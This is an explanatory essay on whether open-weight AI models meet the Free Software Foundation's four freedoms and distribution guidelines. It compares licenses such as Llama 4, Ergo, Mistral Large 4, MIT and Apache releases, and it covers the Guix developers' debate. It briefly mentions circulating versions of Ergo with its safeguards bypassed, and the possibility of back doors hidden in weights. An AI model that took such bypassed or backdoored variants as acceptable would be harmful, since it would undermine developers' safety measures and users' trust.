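# Free Software Freedoms as a Standard for Open-Weight AI Models

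## Software freedom and the parts of a model release

An open-weight AI model is one whose weights anyone can download. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and they determine how it turns input into output. Companies that publish weights often call the model "open" or "open source", though many of them withhold the data and code that produced the weights. The question of whether downloadable weights make a model open resembles one that programmers argued about decades earlier for ordinary software. Their argument produced a detailed test. The Free Software Foundation (FSF), a nonprofit that the programmer Richard Stallman founded in 1985, calls a program free only if its users may run it, study and change it, and share it with or without their changes.

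On December 1, 2026, Amazon published the weights of Ergo, a language model for software engineering and office automation. Amazon (2026) called it "a fully open-weights model" and reported that, according to its customers, open weights "put them in control of their AI". Millward (2026), in *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity*, reported that customers can download the weights from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and then run Ergo on their own hardware and customize it with their own data. Amazon released Ergo under its own license, listed on its Hugging Face page as "amazon-ergo-open-weight-license".

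### The four freedoms

Control is also the idea behind the FSF's test. The full definition appears in the GNU Project's *What is Free Software?* (the GNU Project is Stallman's effort, under way since 1984, to build an operating system entirely out of free software). It grants users four freedoms:

- Freedom 0: to run the program as you wish, for any purpose.
- Freedom 1: to study how the program works, and to change it so that it does your computing as you wish.
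- Freedom 2: to redistribute copies, so that you can help others.
- Freedom 3: to distribute copies of your modified versions to others.

The list of software freedoms starts at 0 because its first item was added later. Around 1990 the list had three freedoms, numbered from 1. Its writers then noticed that they had not mentioned the freedom to run the program, which seemed more basic than the others, so they put it first, as number 0.

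"Free" here refers to freedom, not price. People may sell copies of a free program, and a program that costs nothing can still be nonfree. Everyone who obtains a copy must get all four freedoms, businesses included, so a license that rules out commercial use does not qualify. Neither does a license that the developer can revoke from users who have done nothing wrong. The GNU Project admits that some nonfree licenses fall further short than others, but it considers them all equally unethical.

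Freedom 0 means that nobody forbids or stops you from running the program. It does not guarantee that the program does what you want. A free program may arbitrarily reject certain inputs and still satisfy freedom 0, because freedom 1 lets users remove the offending code and freedom 3 lets them publish the repaired version. The definition therefore depends heavily on freedoms 1 and 3, both of which require that users have the source code.

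### Source code and object code

The condition follows from the way programmers make software. A programmer writes source code, which is text in a language such as C that people can read. A tool called a compiler translates the text into object code, the instructions that a processor carries out. Dive into Systems' *Diving into Assembly*, a textbook chapter, uses a C function that adds two to a number:

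```
int adder2(int a) {
    return a + 2;
}
```

For an ordinary PC processor, the compiler turned this function into fifteen bytes, which programmers write as pairs of characters:

```
55 48 89 e5 89 7d fc 8b 45 fc 83 c0 02 5d c3
```

To make the function add three instead of two, someone with the source changes the 2 to a 3 and recompiles. Someone with only the bytes must work out that the thirteenth holds the number and that the two before it tell the processor to add. This is feasible with fifteen bytes, but nearly hopeless with millions of them and a change more complicated than swapping one number. Buckman and Gay (2002) made a similar point in *A Note on Software*, writing that a person who knows the machine intimately might manage small programs, but any interesting one would take an exhausting effort. In *Free Software*, a lecture at New York University, Stallman (2001) remarked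 that even giving dates four-digit years is extremely hard without source.

Stallman's own grievance began with a fast laser printer that Xerox gave the Artificial Intelligence Lab at MIT, where he worked, around 1980. The printer kept jamming, and the lab's programmers wanted the system to alert waiting users so that one of them would clear the jam. But the printer's software came only as a binary, and Xerox refused to supply the source code, so the lab could run the program but had no way to fix it. Stallman later found a man at Carnegie Mellon University who had a copy of the source code but would not share it because he had signed a nondisclosure agreement.

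The GNU Project defines source code as the preferred form of a program for making changes in, so whatever form a developer edits is the source of that developer's version. Deliberately obscured code does not count. Because the definition depends on what people edit, not on programming languages, one can also ask what the source form of a font or a file of weights is.

### Free software and open source

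Most people know free software as "open source", a term that part of the free software community began campaigning for when it broke away in 1998. Stallman concedes in *Why Open Source Misses the Point of Free Software* that the two terms cover almost the same programs, but their supporters have different aims. Free software supporters argue on moral grounds that users deserve control over their own computing, and that a nonfree program wrongs them however well it works. Open source supporters mostly make the practical argument that code becomes more powerful and reliable when many people can change and share it. In Stallman's example, an open source enthusiast who sees an excellent proprietary program asks for a copy, while a free software activist turns it down and backs a project to write a free replacement. This is a free software advocate's account of open source supporters, and he acknowledges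 that a minority of them do talk about freedom.

The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the official definition of open source software, has written a separate definition for AI. Many people use "open source" more loosely than the official definitions do, to mean only that they can look at the code. Stallman prefers to call this "source available". He also avoids the word "open" for language models. When Hall asked him in 2026, in *The FOSS Force Interview With Richard Stallman*, whether genuinely free or open AI systems are possible, he replied that he had no interest in whether they are "open"; he asks whether a program is free.

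### What a language model consists of

Developers build a language model in stages, and each stage produces something different. No programmer writes the model's behavior as source code for a compiler to translate.

A language model's architecture is the design of its neural network, which is made up of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed function. For example, a unit with inputs x₁, x₂ and x₃ computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ and applies the function to that. The architecture specifies how many layers there are, how large they are and what connects to what. Most current models use a design called the transformer, which has a mechanism that emphasizes the most relevant parts of the input. Programmers write the architecture as ordinary readable code, but it is useless without good values for the weights,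 which start out more or less random.

Those values come from training. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, describe how developers first collect an immense number of examples from across the internet, remove duplicates and filter out harmful material. They then feed this training data through the network for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. At each step a language model predicts the next piece of text, and the training code measures the error, L. It then moves every weight slightly in the direction that would have made the error smaller:

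w → w − η · ∂L/∂w

The last term is the rate at which the error changes as that one weight changes. The learning rate, η, is a step size that the developers choose. It is one of many training settings, along with the number of examples per step and how the weights get their starting values. The training inputs are the data, the code and the settings.

This first long run produces a base model. Developers then fine-tune it, which means training its weights further on new examples to suit a purpose such as answering questions. They may also reward the model for good outputs and penalize it for bad ones. Each stage changes the same set of weights, so a company can publish the finished model without publishing the base model or the examples used in later training.

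A model's weights need a program to run them. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) calls this program the inference code and defines it as the code that implements the trained model, given its weights and architecture. Users can run Amazon's Ergo, which has 1.1 trillion weights, with SGLang or vLLM, two popular tools for serving open-weight models, according to the TechCrunch report in Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026). Commercial products add other components. Bengio and colleagues give the example of ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with a chat interface, content processing and web access.

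A model comes with at least two bodies of source code, one for training it and one for running it, and a developer can release either without the other. The weights are harder to classify. *Free/Open Source Software in the Era of AI Hype* (2025), a lecture at Télécom Paris, treats them as data. *The Model Openness Framework* (2024), which sets out a rating scheme published by the Linux Foundation, does the same and concludes that open-data licenses fit them better than open-source ones. But the weights also determine what the model does with its input, as the program does in ordinary software.

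### Three kinds of release

A closed service keeps all of these parts on the company's computers. Users send text and receive text back through a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets other programs use the model. Stallman complained to Hall that most of the language models people hear about work this way, so users cannot even try to patch the binary.

The user of an open-weight model gets the weights and enough code to run them. *The Model Openness Framework* recommends the term "open-weight" for models whose makers promote them as open source only because the weights are available. Many such releases come with a technical report that gives limited information about the training data, and users have to trust the maker's account. Amazon's phrase "fully open-weights" describes this kind of release. The word "fully" applies to the weights and does not by itself indicate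 whether the data or training code is available.

A fully open model comes with its training inputs as well. The OLMo series of language models is a good example. *OLMo* (2024) lists what its makers handed over in the first release:

- the training code, and the weights of models with up to 7 billion parameters;
- more than 500 checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved every 1,000 steps during training;
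- all the measurements logged along the way;
- the full text collection used for pretraining, called Dolma, with tools that show which data the model saw at each step.

*2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes a similar release for models of up to 32 billion parameters. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports a 32-billion-parameter base model that outperformed the fully open Marin 32B and Apertus 70B, and came within a few points of strong open-weight models on mathematics and code. Those comparisons date from December 2025 and involve fairly small models, whereas Ergo has about 34 times as many parameters.

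The table shows what developers normally publish. Individual releases depart from it, most often in the open-weight column.

| Part | Closed service | Open-weight model | Fully open model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Rarely in full | Yes | Yes |
| Training data | No | Usually a description at most | Yes |
| Training code and settings | No | Usually incomplete | Yes |
| Checkpoints and logs from training | No | Rarely | Often |
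| Final weights | No | Yes | Yes |
| Fine-tuning examples and code | No | Sometimes in part | Yes |
| Program that runs the model | No, the company runs it | Yes, often a general tool from another developer | Yes |

### What "open" can refer to

The table records only what a developer releases. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* notes that experts disagree about which parts a developer must share for a model to count as open source. The Linux Foundation's scheme divides a release into 15 components. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), which came out of the Columbia Convening, distinguishes describing which components are available from prescribing which should be, and it classes the Linux Foundation's scheme as prescriptive.

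Users' freedom to use a model depends on its license as well as on access to its files. A company can post weights publicly under terms that forbid certain purposes or users (a use restriction), and the file is the same whatever the terms. Users can also lose freedoms the developer granted when another company redistributes the software. MIT released the X Window System, a program for displaying windows on a screen, under a free license. Computer manufacturers adapted it, compiled it and shipped the binaries under nondisclosure agreements, so millions of people had X without any of the freedoms. Stallman concluded that whether X was free depended on which copies you considered, MIT's or the manufacturers'. In response, he devised copyleft, a license condition that requires anyone who passes a program on to pass on the freedoms too.

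A user may have a model's files and the necessary permissions but still get little from them. Inspectability is an outsider's practical ability to find out how a model works and why it behaves as it does. Modifiability is the legal right and practical ability to change that behavior. In software, the standard failure of modifiability is "tivoization", named after the TiVo video recorder. The device contains free code with published source, but it won't run modified versions that lack the maker's signature. The GNU Project considers such binaries nonfree.

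For large models, size and cost become obstacles before signatures do. At four bits per weight, Ergo takes up about 550 gigabytes, far more than a home computer's memory can hold. It was also unclear how easy Ergo would be to run at first, according to the TechCrunch report that Slashdot quoted, because Amazon had optimized it for its own chips. Retraining, which means producing new weights from scratch, is much less attainable. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading system this way at hundreds of millions of dollars. Fine-tuning costs far less and needs only the weights. It is roughly what Amazon means by control when it invites customers to adapt Ergo with their own data. The Free Software Foundation also wants users to have everything they need to control their computing, including the training data.

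## The four freedoms applied to open-weight licenses

Licenses for open-weight models set out what users may do with the weights, and range from a few sentences of permission to long agreements that list banned purposes. A license can fail the FSF's test on its wording alone, regardless of whether weights are source code or whether users also need the training data.

### Licenses that grant all four freedoms

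DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, released its R1 model in January 2025 under the MIT license. The license, reproduced in Loyola University Chicago's *Open Source Licenses*, permits anyone who obtains a copy to "deal in the Software without restriction", including the rights to use, copy and modify it. Anyone who passes on copies must include the copyright notice and the license text. A user of R1 may therefore run it for any purpose (freedom 0), change it (freedom 1), and share it with or without changes (freedoms 2 and 3).

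OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models, under the Apache 2.0 license in August 2025. The license grants permission under the developer's patents as well as its copyright, and sets no limits on who may use the work or for what purpose. *License groups*, a file from the Gentoo Linux distribution, lists Apache 2.0 among the licenses that the FSF has approved.

### Meta's Llama license

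Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025) grants a worldwide, royalty-free right to "use, reproduce, distribute, copy, create derivative works of, and make modifications to" the model. On its own, this grant would cover all four freedoms, but later clauses withdraw much of it.

Under Llama 4's license, a company whose products had more than 700 million monthly active users in the month before the model's release must request a separate license, which Meta "may grant to you in its sole discretion". Until Meta agrees, the company may not use the model, even for research. The threshold applies only at release, so a company that passes it later keeps its rights. Very few companies are that large, but the FSF's test requires that every user have the four freedoms.

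Everyone else must follow Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* (2025), which forms part of the license. Much of the policy covers crimes such as fraud and human trafficking, but it also prohibits activities that are often lawful, including "Military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications" and "Operation of critical infrastructure, transportation technologies, or heavy machinery". On a plain reading, this bars a railway engineer from using Llama 4 to help run trains, though a court might read these items narrowly because they come under a heading about activities that risk death or injury.

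Under the policy's last section, individuals who live in the European Union and companies with their main office there do not receive the license's rights to multimodal models, which handle images as well as text. Both Llama 4 models that Meta released are multimodal, so the exclusion covers the whole release. EU residents may still use products that other companies build with the models.

Meta's terms for Llama 4 also restrict freedom 1, because they rule out the kind of repair it is meant to allow. Users may modify the model, but they may not "intentionally circumvent or remove usage restrictions or other safety measures" or turn on functions that Meta has disabled.

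People who share Llama 4, changed or unchanged, must include the license agreement and display "Built with Llama". If they distribute a model that they trained or improved with Llama or its outputs, its name must begin with "Llama". The GNU Project tolerates some naming rules as long as they don't hamper people's ability to release their changes, so these requirements alone might be acceptable. The bigger problem is that the same use policy binds everyone who receives a copy.

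Users can also lose the license without misusing the model. If a user sues anyone, claiming that Llama 4 infringes the user's intellectual property, the license ends that day and the user must delete the model. A novelist who fine-tuned Llama 4 and later sued Meta, claiming that the model infringed the copyright in her books, would have to give up her fine-tuned version too.

In January 2025, the FSF reviewed the Llama 3.1 version of this license and concluded that "this is not a free software license and you should not use it", as quoted in Slashdot's *FSF* (2025). The FSF objected that the license denied users their freedom and gave Meta powers that "should only be exercised through lawmaking by democratically-elected governments". It added that the license did not address the particular problems that machine learning raises for software freedom.

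By then, Meta had already dropped one restriction in Llama 3.1, a ban on using Llama to improve other language models (Mitchell, 2024, *Llama 3 versus LLama 3.1 License Terms*). But the user threshold and the use policy remained, and both appear again in Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024) and in the Llama 4 agreement, so the FSF's reasons also apply to the later versions.

The Open Source Initiative's *Meta’s LLaMa license is still not Open Source* endorsed the FSF's evaluation. It found that the license fails freedom 0 and the two points of the Open Source Definition that prohibit discrimination against users and against fields of activity. It also objected that newer versions exclude everyone in the European Union, but this overstates the exclusion in the Llama 4 policy.

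### Limits on companies that host models

In 2026, several developers of very large models adopted a narrower restriction, aimed at businesses that sell access to models. The French company Mistral released the weights of Mistral Large 4 on October 29 and advertises the model as "Fully open-weight". Its license is a modified version of the MIT license and, according to *Mistral Large 4* (Cornelißen, 2026), permits use, modification, further training and redistribution, including for commercial purposes.

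The exception applies to any company that runs a "Model as a Service" business, either directly or through an affiliate. In such a business, outsiders access a model through an API and largely control its inputs, settings or training data. The company needs a separate license from Mistral for every commercial use of Large 4. Products that build the model into specific features do not count as Model as a Service, but as Cornelißen points out, the license leaves unclear when customers of a more flexible product have "meaningful control over the inputs".

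Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, has also tightened its license terms. It released Kimi K2 (2025) under the MIT license with the added condition that products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue display the name "Kimi K2". Requiring credit does not stop anyone from running a model. For Kimi K3, whose weights came out in July 2026, Cornelißen reports that Moonshot still requires very large products to display the name, but also requires hosting companies whose group revenue reaches $20 million to enter a separate agreement.

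Amazon's license for Ergo combines a limit on hosting with a use policy. *Amazon Ergo* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes it as more generous than its name suggests, but not an open source license. Businesses may fine-tune Ergo, sell it and put it in their own products. A company that offers Ergo to others through an API needs a separate contract if its revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeds $20 million in twelve months. All revenue counts, so a large manufacturer with a small hosting business would need a contract. The use policy requires human oversight, testing and notices to end users when Ergo contributes to decisions about credit, medicine, employment or law.

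Two more of Ergo's terms bear on freedom 1. Users may not bypass the model's safeguards or use Ergo to reconstruct its training data. The second term forbids one way of studying the model, and users cannot get the training data from Amazon either.

Limits on hosting restrict freedom 0. A company that offers a model through an API runs it for other people without giving them a copy, and the FSF's definition protects that use like any other. The limits therefore make Mistral Large 4 and Kimi K3 nonfree, although most users would never run into them directly. They may still affect users indirectly, because the standard version of Large 4 needs eight data-center GPUs. Most teams would have to rent the hardware or rely on a hosting company, and Mistral decides which companies may host the model.

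### Responsible AI licenses

A Responsible AI License (RAIL) lets a developer forbid harmful uses of a model, such as surveillance or crime prediction. Responsible AI Licenses, the initiative behind these licenses, explains that where a RAIL permits derivative works, every use of a derivative "must abide by the behavioral-use restrictions". The mechanism resembles copyleft, which also applies to each copy but passes on freedoms instead of prohibitions.

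Some RAILs allow only research, while the OpenRAIL subclass permits free access and commercial reuse, subject to the license's restrictions. *Responsible AI Licenses (RAIL)*, a guide from the software security company Mend.io, notes that anyone can write a version with more or fewer restrictions than the templates, and that the RAIL initiative does not govern those versions.

The table shows how each license does on its wording alone, whatever else the developer withholds.

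| License | Freedom 0: run | Freedom 1: study and change | Freedom 2: share copies | Freedom 3: share changed versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT (DeepSeek-R1) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Apache 2.0 (gpt-oss) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Kimi K3 | Not for larger hosting companies | No known limit | No known limit | No known limit |
| Mistral Large 4 | Not for hosting companies | Yes | Yes, with the license notice | Yes, with the license notice |
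| OpenRAIL | No: banned purposes | Yes, for permitted uses | Only with the restrictions attached | Only with the restrictions attached |
| Ergo | No: use policy, limit on larger hosting companies | In part: no bypassing safeguards or reconstructing data | Only with Amazon's terms attached | Only with Amazon's terms attached |
| Llama 4 | No: use policy, user threshold, EU exclusion | In part: no removing safety measures | Only with Meta's terms attached | Only with Meta's terms attached, and "Llama" in the name |

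### The dispute over use restrictions

The FSF published its case against RAIL in April 2026. In a summary that wxie (2026) reposted in *RAIL*, the FSF calls any license that denies users their freedom "by definition nonfree and unethical". The "nonfree" part is hard to dispute, since a ban on surveillance limits freedom 0, but the charge that RAIL is unethical needs more argument.

Slashdot's *Free Software Foundation Says 'Responsible AI' Licenses Which Restrict Harmful Uses* quotes the main steps of the Free Software Foundation's (FSF) argument against Responsible AI Licenses (RAIL). These licenses do not require developers to supply what users need to control their computing: the complete training inputs, training settings, trained model and source code of the surrounding software. A developer can therefore hold power over users while advertising a license that sounds ethical. The FSF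 would rather reduce injustice through public support for free tools, strong copyleft licenses, and entrusting copyrights to organizations that have the resources to enforce copyleft. It also expects more free software to give people more ethical tools to choose from.

The complaint about training inputs is accurate, but it applies equally to the MIT and Apache 2.0 licenses, neither of which requires a developer to supply source, so it cannot be why the FSF accepts those licenses and rejects RAIL. RAIL differs from them by restricting use, and the FSF's founder had already made a fuller argument against such restrictions.

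Stallman argues in *Why programs must not limit the freedom to run them* that use restrictions would achieve little. A ban on fraud would add nothing where fraud is already a crime. A ban on torture would not restrain a government that tortures, because developers would have to enforce the license through that government's courts, which would dismiss the suit. Other bans would cover activities people disagree about. For example, the animal rights group PETA proposed a license that would prohibit using software to cause pain to animals with a spinal column, but Stallman supports medical experiments on animals.

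If every developer added their own prohibitions on use, someone using a system with hundreds of components would have to check all their licenses before each task. Stallman expects most people would switch to proprietary systems. He also thinks the restrictions are wrong in principle, and compares them to selling pens with conditions on what the buyer may write. Someone may use a pen to order the torture of a dissident, but Stallman does not think this entitles the maker to control what people write.

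Supporters of use restrictions start from a dilemma for researchers. *Responsible AI licenses (RAIL)* (2025), a set of slides from Critical Science Reading Group, points out that science depends on open sharing and that some publishers require it, but people can misuse what researchers share. The slides cite 2022 work by Urbina and colleagues on how a model trained to discover drugs could instead generate biochemical weapons. A developer who has released a model under an ordinary open source license has no say in how others use it.

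Responsible AI Licenses warns that the dilemma can hinder the spread of research. If a worried developer would otherwise publish nothing, a restricted release gives users more. The FSF would reject the comparison, but someone who wants to study or fine-tune a model can do far more with OpenRAIL weights than with a closed service.

The weapons example is a weak argument for license restrictions, because someone planning a chemical attack will not be deterred by a breach of contract. Use restrictions are more likely to work against companies with lawyers and reputations to protect, and for uses that are legal but objectionable, such as crime prediction in a country that has not regulated it. A license can take effect there years before a law does. But the FSF's complaint about the Llama license is also strongest in such cases, because a private developer would be making a rule that the legislature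 has not made.

Many developers have nonetheless adopted such clauses. *Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses is Necessary* counted 41,700 models under RAIL licenses on Hugging Face in January 2024, compared with 66,402 under Apache licenses and 30,555 under MIT. Many of the 41,700 are probably modified versions of a few popular models, since the terms carry over to every derivative. Standardizing the clauses, as the paper proposes, would ease the burden Stallman predicted of checking licenses, but it would not answer his objection in principle.

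*New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (2025) reports that the Llama family, Google's Gemma models and many of DeepSeek's models have use restrictions, although DeepSeek released R1 without them. It also reports that PEReN, a French government center for digital regulation, prefers very open models whose licenses forbid unethical uses.

There is much less evidence that the clauses change what people do. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* calls for more research on their effectiveness and for ways to track compliance. In *Open RAIL-M Is More Unclear Than Scary*, Mitchell (2023), a lawyer, examined one widely used RAIL. The wording left him wondering "how much of the point was expressing ethical concern" and how much was going after unethical uses. The day after Ergo's release, Cornelißen reported that versions with the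 safeguards bypassed were already circulating on Hugging Face, in breach of the use policy.

### Whether the terms bind anyone

It is also uncertain whether developers own anything in the weights that a license could cover. An ordinary software license relies on copyright law, which forbids copying without permission, and the license gives that permission on certain conditions. Copyright generally protects what a human author created. Programmers write the training code, but an automatic procedure calculates the weights, so the weights may not qualify. If they don't, nobody needs the developer's permission to copy them, and a license that relies on copyright alone cannot impose conditions.

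Developers can try to fill the gap with a contract. Under Meta's license for its "intellectual property or other rights" in Llama 4, people agree to the terms by clicking "I Accept" or by using or distributing any part of the model. *Responsible AI Licenses (RAIL)* describes a similar approach, which combines a copyright license with an agreement that users accept before they download. But a contract binds only those who agree to it, so someone who got the weights from a third party and never saw the terms could argue that they aren't bound. Even where copyright does apply, Stallman doubts that it can support conditions on use.

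The uncertainty over whether copyright covers model weights matters little to users of gpt-oss and DeepSeek-R1, because they already have permission for everything they might want to do. It matters more for copyleft, the FSF's preferred remedy. A license that required people to share their modified weights would depend on the same doubtful copyright as RAIL, so it might bind the code around a model but not the weights. Llama is still not free in practice, since a cautious company will follow Meta's terms rather than test them in court.

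### A free license without the training inputs

The Free Software Foundation's *Various Licenses and Comments about Them* classifies each license by whether it is free, whether it is copyleft, whether it is compatible with the GNU GPL, and whether it causes practical problems. These criteria apply to the license, not to any particular release, so the MIT license is a free software license whether a developer attaches it to a complete set of source files or to a single file of weights.

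DeepSeek and OpenAI released their weights under free licenses but kept their training data private, which the MIT and Apache 2.0 licenses allow. Meta discloses little more about Llama 4. OSAI Index's *Llama 4*, an entry in a European index of model openness, records only a loose description of the training data as a mix that includes publicly available material. If Meta switched Llama 4 to the MIT license, the model would satisfy all four freedoms in the table, but its users would have the same files as before.

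## Binary blobs and the rule that working information needs source

A free license does not guarantee that users receive a work in a form they can change. The *Free System Distribution Guidelines (GNU FSDG)* of the Free Software Foundation (FSF) address this by covering the form of a file as well as its license. They set out what a GNU/Linux distribution, or distro, must do for the FSF to list it as wholly free. A distro is a complete operating system that combines the kernel Linux, which controls the hardware, with thousands of other packages. The guidelines do not mention AI models, so anyone who wants to put gpt-oss or DeepSeek-R1 in a free distro has to work out how the rules apply.

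### What the guidelines require

The central rule is that a free distro must make all "information for practical use" available under a free license and in source form, meaning the form people prefer for making changes. The term covers software, documentation, fonts and other data with a direct function. Even a font, which mostly describes the shapes of letters, needs source.

A separate rule deals with firmware, the software that runs a component such as a Wi-Fi chip. Many components need the operating system to load their firmware each time they start. If the manufacturer supplies it only as object code and under a nonfree license, the FSF calls it a blob, and a free distro must remove it. Some blobs are separate files. Others sit inside the source code of a driver, the program through which the kernel operates a device, as a long array of numbers. In this made-up C file, the array called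 `firmware` holds the fifteen bytes of the compiled `adder2` function from earlier:

```
const unsigned char firmware[] = {0x55, 0x48, 0x89, 0xe5, 0x89,
    0x7d, 0xfc, 0x8b, 0x45, 0xfc, 0x83, 0xc0, 0x02, 0x5d, 0xc3};
const int sines[] = {0, 174, 342, 500};
```

A compiler accepts the whole file as source, but the bytes are as hard to change as before. The `sines` array, by contrast, lists the sines of 0, 10, 20 and 30 degrees in thousandths, and a programmer would edit it in that form. The guidelines warn that not every array of numbers in a driver is firmware, and that people need to understand what the data is for before they decide.

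The FSF has looser license requirements for data that does no practical job, which it regards as an adornment to the system. For example, a free game may come with a fictional world map and graphics that nobody has permission to modify. A distro can include them as long as the license lets people copy and redistribute them, commercially or not.

A free distro must also be self-hosting, meaning that people can develop and build it with the tools it provides. It therefore cannot include a free program that only a nonfree compiler can build. The FSF exempts small systems for devices such as wireless routers, because development on them is impractical, but people must still be able to build these systems on a complete free distro.

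Finally, a free distro may not steer users toward nonfree software or contain back doors. The FSF does not delist a distro for including something nonfree by mistake, but the developers must commit to removing it once someone reports it.

### The rules applied to weights

The blob rule does not exclude gpt-oss. It applies only to object code under a nonfree license, and OpenAI released gpt-oss under Apache 2.0. It is also doubtful that weights are object code, since no compiler produced them from a program's text. Llama 4 has a nonfree license, but the central rule already excludes it for that reason.

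The Free Software Foundation also uses a looser definition of blobs. Its *Explaining Why We Don't Endorse Other Systems* describes them as "pieces of object code distributed without source" and does not mention the license. Under this definition, a compiled program released without source is a blob even if it has an Apache license. The central rule also requires source form whatever the license. Whether weights are object code remains an open question.

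The exemption for art does not cover weights. A speech recognition program is useless without the weights that turn sound into text, whereas a game would play the same way with different graphics. An image generator's weights are also functional, even if its pictures are art, because they do the work of a drawing program. Debian, a large volunteer-run distro, avoids this question because, as Poli's *Free system distributions* points out, it applies the same standards to every kind of work.

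The remaining rule is the source-form rule, which gpt-oss breaks only if its weights are not source. Source is defined as the form people prefer for making changes. People do change models by fine-tuning the weights, but a developer who wants to alter what a model learned from its original data may prefer to change the data and retrain.

Richard Stallman, the FSF's founder, has addressed a similar case in 3D printing. An STL file describes an object's surface as a mesh of small triangles. People can edit the mesh, but a designer who wants to move a hole would normally change the original design and export a new STL file. In *Free Hardware and Free Hardware Designs*, Stallman says that STL is not source code and that repositories should not accept it, except perhaps alongside the real source. By that reasoning, a file is not source just because people can edit it. The comparison with weights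 is imperfect, because model developers themselves fine-tune weights at several stages, whereas a designer has little reason to edit triangles. In its own case for training data, the FSF instead compares training with compilation.

Whether gpt-oss meets the self-hosting rule also depends on whether weights count as source. If they do, there is nothing to build. If they are a product of training, a distro would need the data, the training code and free tools to run that code. Read literally, the rule covers tools but not hardware, so a model that takes months to train on thousands of chips could still pass.

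| FSDG rule | gpt-oss (Apache 2.0) | Llama 4 (Meta's license) |
|---|---|---|
| Free license for practical information | Passes | Fails |
| Source form | Passes only if weights are source | Passes only if weights are source |
| Removal of nonfree firmware | Does not apply | Doubtful, but the license already excludes it |
| Exemption for non-functional data | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| Self-hosting | Passes only if weights are source | Passes only if weights are source |
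| No steering toward nonfree information | No problem if the weights are free | A free program may not suggest downloading it |
| No back doors | None known, but hard to check | None known, but hard to check |

### The debate among Guix developers

The GNU Guix distro has had to make such decisions. According to GNU Guix's *Software Freedom*, it follows the FSDG and removes nonfree parts from otherwise free programs before distributing their source. In April 2023, a contributor asked whether Guix should package the weights of VOSK, a set of speech recognition models under the Apache license. Prior (2023) found little help in the FSDG and put the general question to the FSF's licensing team and the Guix developers in *Guidelines for pre-trained ML model weight binaries*.

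Simon Tournier, another contributor, replied that weights are data, so only their license should matter. He argued that Guix lacked the resources to retrain most models, and that randomness in training would make it almost impossible to reproduce the same file. Guix already included reference genomes, which also result from long processing that nobody at Guix repeats. Another participant, Kyle, objected that developers can remove the randomness by fixing the random seeds, except with certain settings on proprietary graphics chips. However, the FSDG require the form people prefer for making changes, not an identical copy, and someone who changes the data wants a different result anyway.

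Nathan Dehnel was uncomfortable with models that come without their training data, because someone could hide a back door in the weights. Tournier answered that retraining would reproduce any bias or back door, so users would still depend on experts to find it. Dehnel agreed that retraining would not fix this, but argued that published data would let any expert find the problem and warn others, as happens with ordinary security flaws. He also compared the cost objection to saying in the 1980s that source code was no answer to back doors because most users could not compile it. Tools that made checking practical came later. Dehnel's argument is a good reason to want the data, but it does not show that weights fail the FSDG's definition of source.

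Ludovic Courtès, Guix's founder, called neural networks a threat to user autonomy. Training one takes expensive hardware and huge amounts of data, and he thought doing so was nearly impossible without proprietary software. Even so, he suggested that Guix might start by deciding case by case.

The most specific proposal came from a contributor called zamfofex, who wanted Guix to accept Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine. Guix would accept a network if users could make their own version with free software, on hardware they own, within a few minutes to a few weeks. They could start from the existing network. Leela Chess Zero passes because it comes with a program for training specialized networks. This test depends on what users can do, regardless of whether weights are source. But unlike a license or a definition of source, its result would vary with the size of the model and the user's hardware.

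Guix's existing packages made a strict rule awkward. GNU Backgammon, part of the GNU Project, includes neural network weights without the software that trained them. Russ Allbery, who once maintained its Debian package, pointed out that those weights have no source if source means training data. *Why you cannot apt install an LLM yet* (Pappacoda, 2025) quotes him as saying that he had not given this much thought because the program predates the craze for language models. Backgammon is therefore a weak precedent, since nobody seems to have decided the question when packaging it.

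Tournier (2023) summarized Guix's practice that July in the same discussion. If a program's weights are in a separate file, as with the Go program Leela Zero, Guix can package the program alone and leave users to fetch the weights. If the weights and code are mixed together, as in Backgammon, Guix distributes both if the license complies with the FSDG. This allowed packaging to continue, but it makes the treatment of weights depend on where developers store them. The FSDG, by contrast, require a distro to remove nonfree firmware wherever it is stored.

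Tournier was still waiting for an answer from the FSF when he wrote this. Another developer, Andreas Enge, suggested in September 2023 that Guix might leave out neural network software entirely, because packaging programs whose models only large companies can train may help those companies trap users. The developers did not settle on a rule. In March 2025, a user asked how to package biology tools that depend on separate weights. Someone replied that people had discussed the issue on the mailing list but had probably not reached a consensus, according to Guix's *IRC channel logs* (2025).

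The question has been easier for Fedora, a distro that the FSF does not endorse. When a developer asked about weights for the machine learning library PyTorch, one person replied that weights count as content and that Fedora can ship them if their license complies with its policy (*Packaging Weights/Pre-trained models for PyTorch*, a discussion opened by kaitlynabdo). Tournier takes the same position, which doesn't require deciding what a model's source is.

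### Removing firmware from Linux

The blob rule has had much larger effects on ordinary hardware. Linux includes some nonfree firmware and requests more when it detects a device that needs it. Linux-libre is a modified version of the kernel for fully free distros. Its developers delete the nonfree parts, including those written as source code, disable the requests for firmware, and remove documentation that points to it. They do not write replacements, so devices that depend on the firmware may work badly or not at all.

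This work is ongoing because each new version of Linux supports more devices. The August 2026 release disabled newly added firmware for AMD and Nvidia graphics chips, among others, according to *GNU Linux-libre 7.2-gnu* (Freedo, 2026; Freedo is the project's mascot). People often train and run AI models on these chips, so a user who follows the FSDG strictly may have free weights and free software to run them, but no free way to use the hardware that makes them fast. Two months earlier, the project had warned that few x86 processors, the kind in most PCs, could still run in freedom (Freedo, 2026, *GNU Linux-libre 7.1-gnu*).

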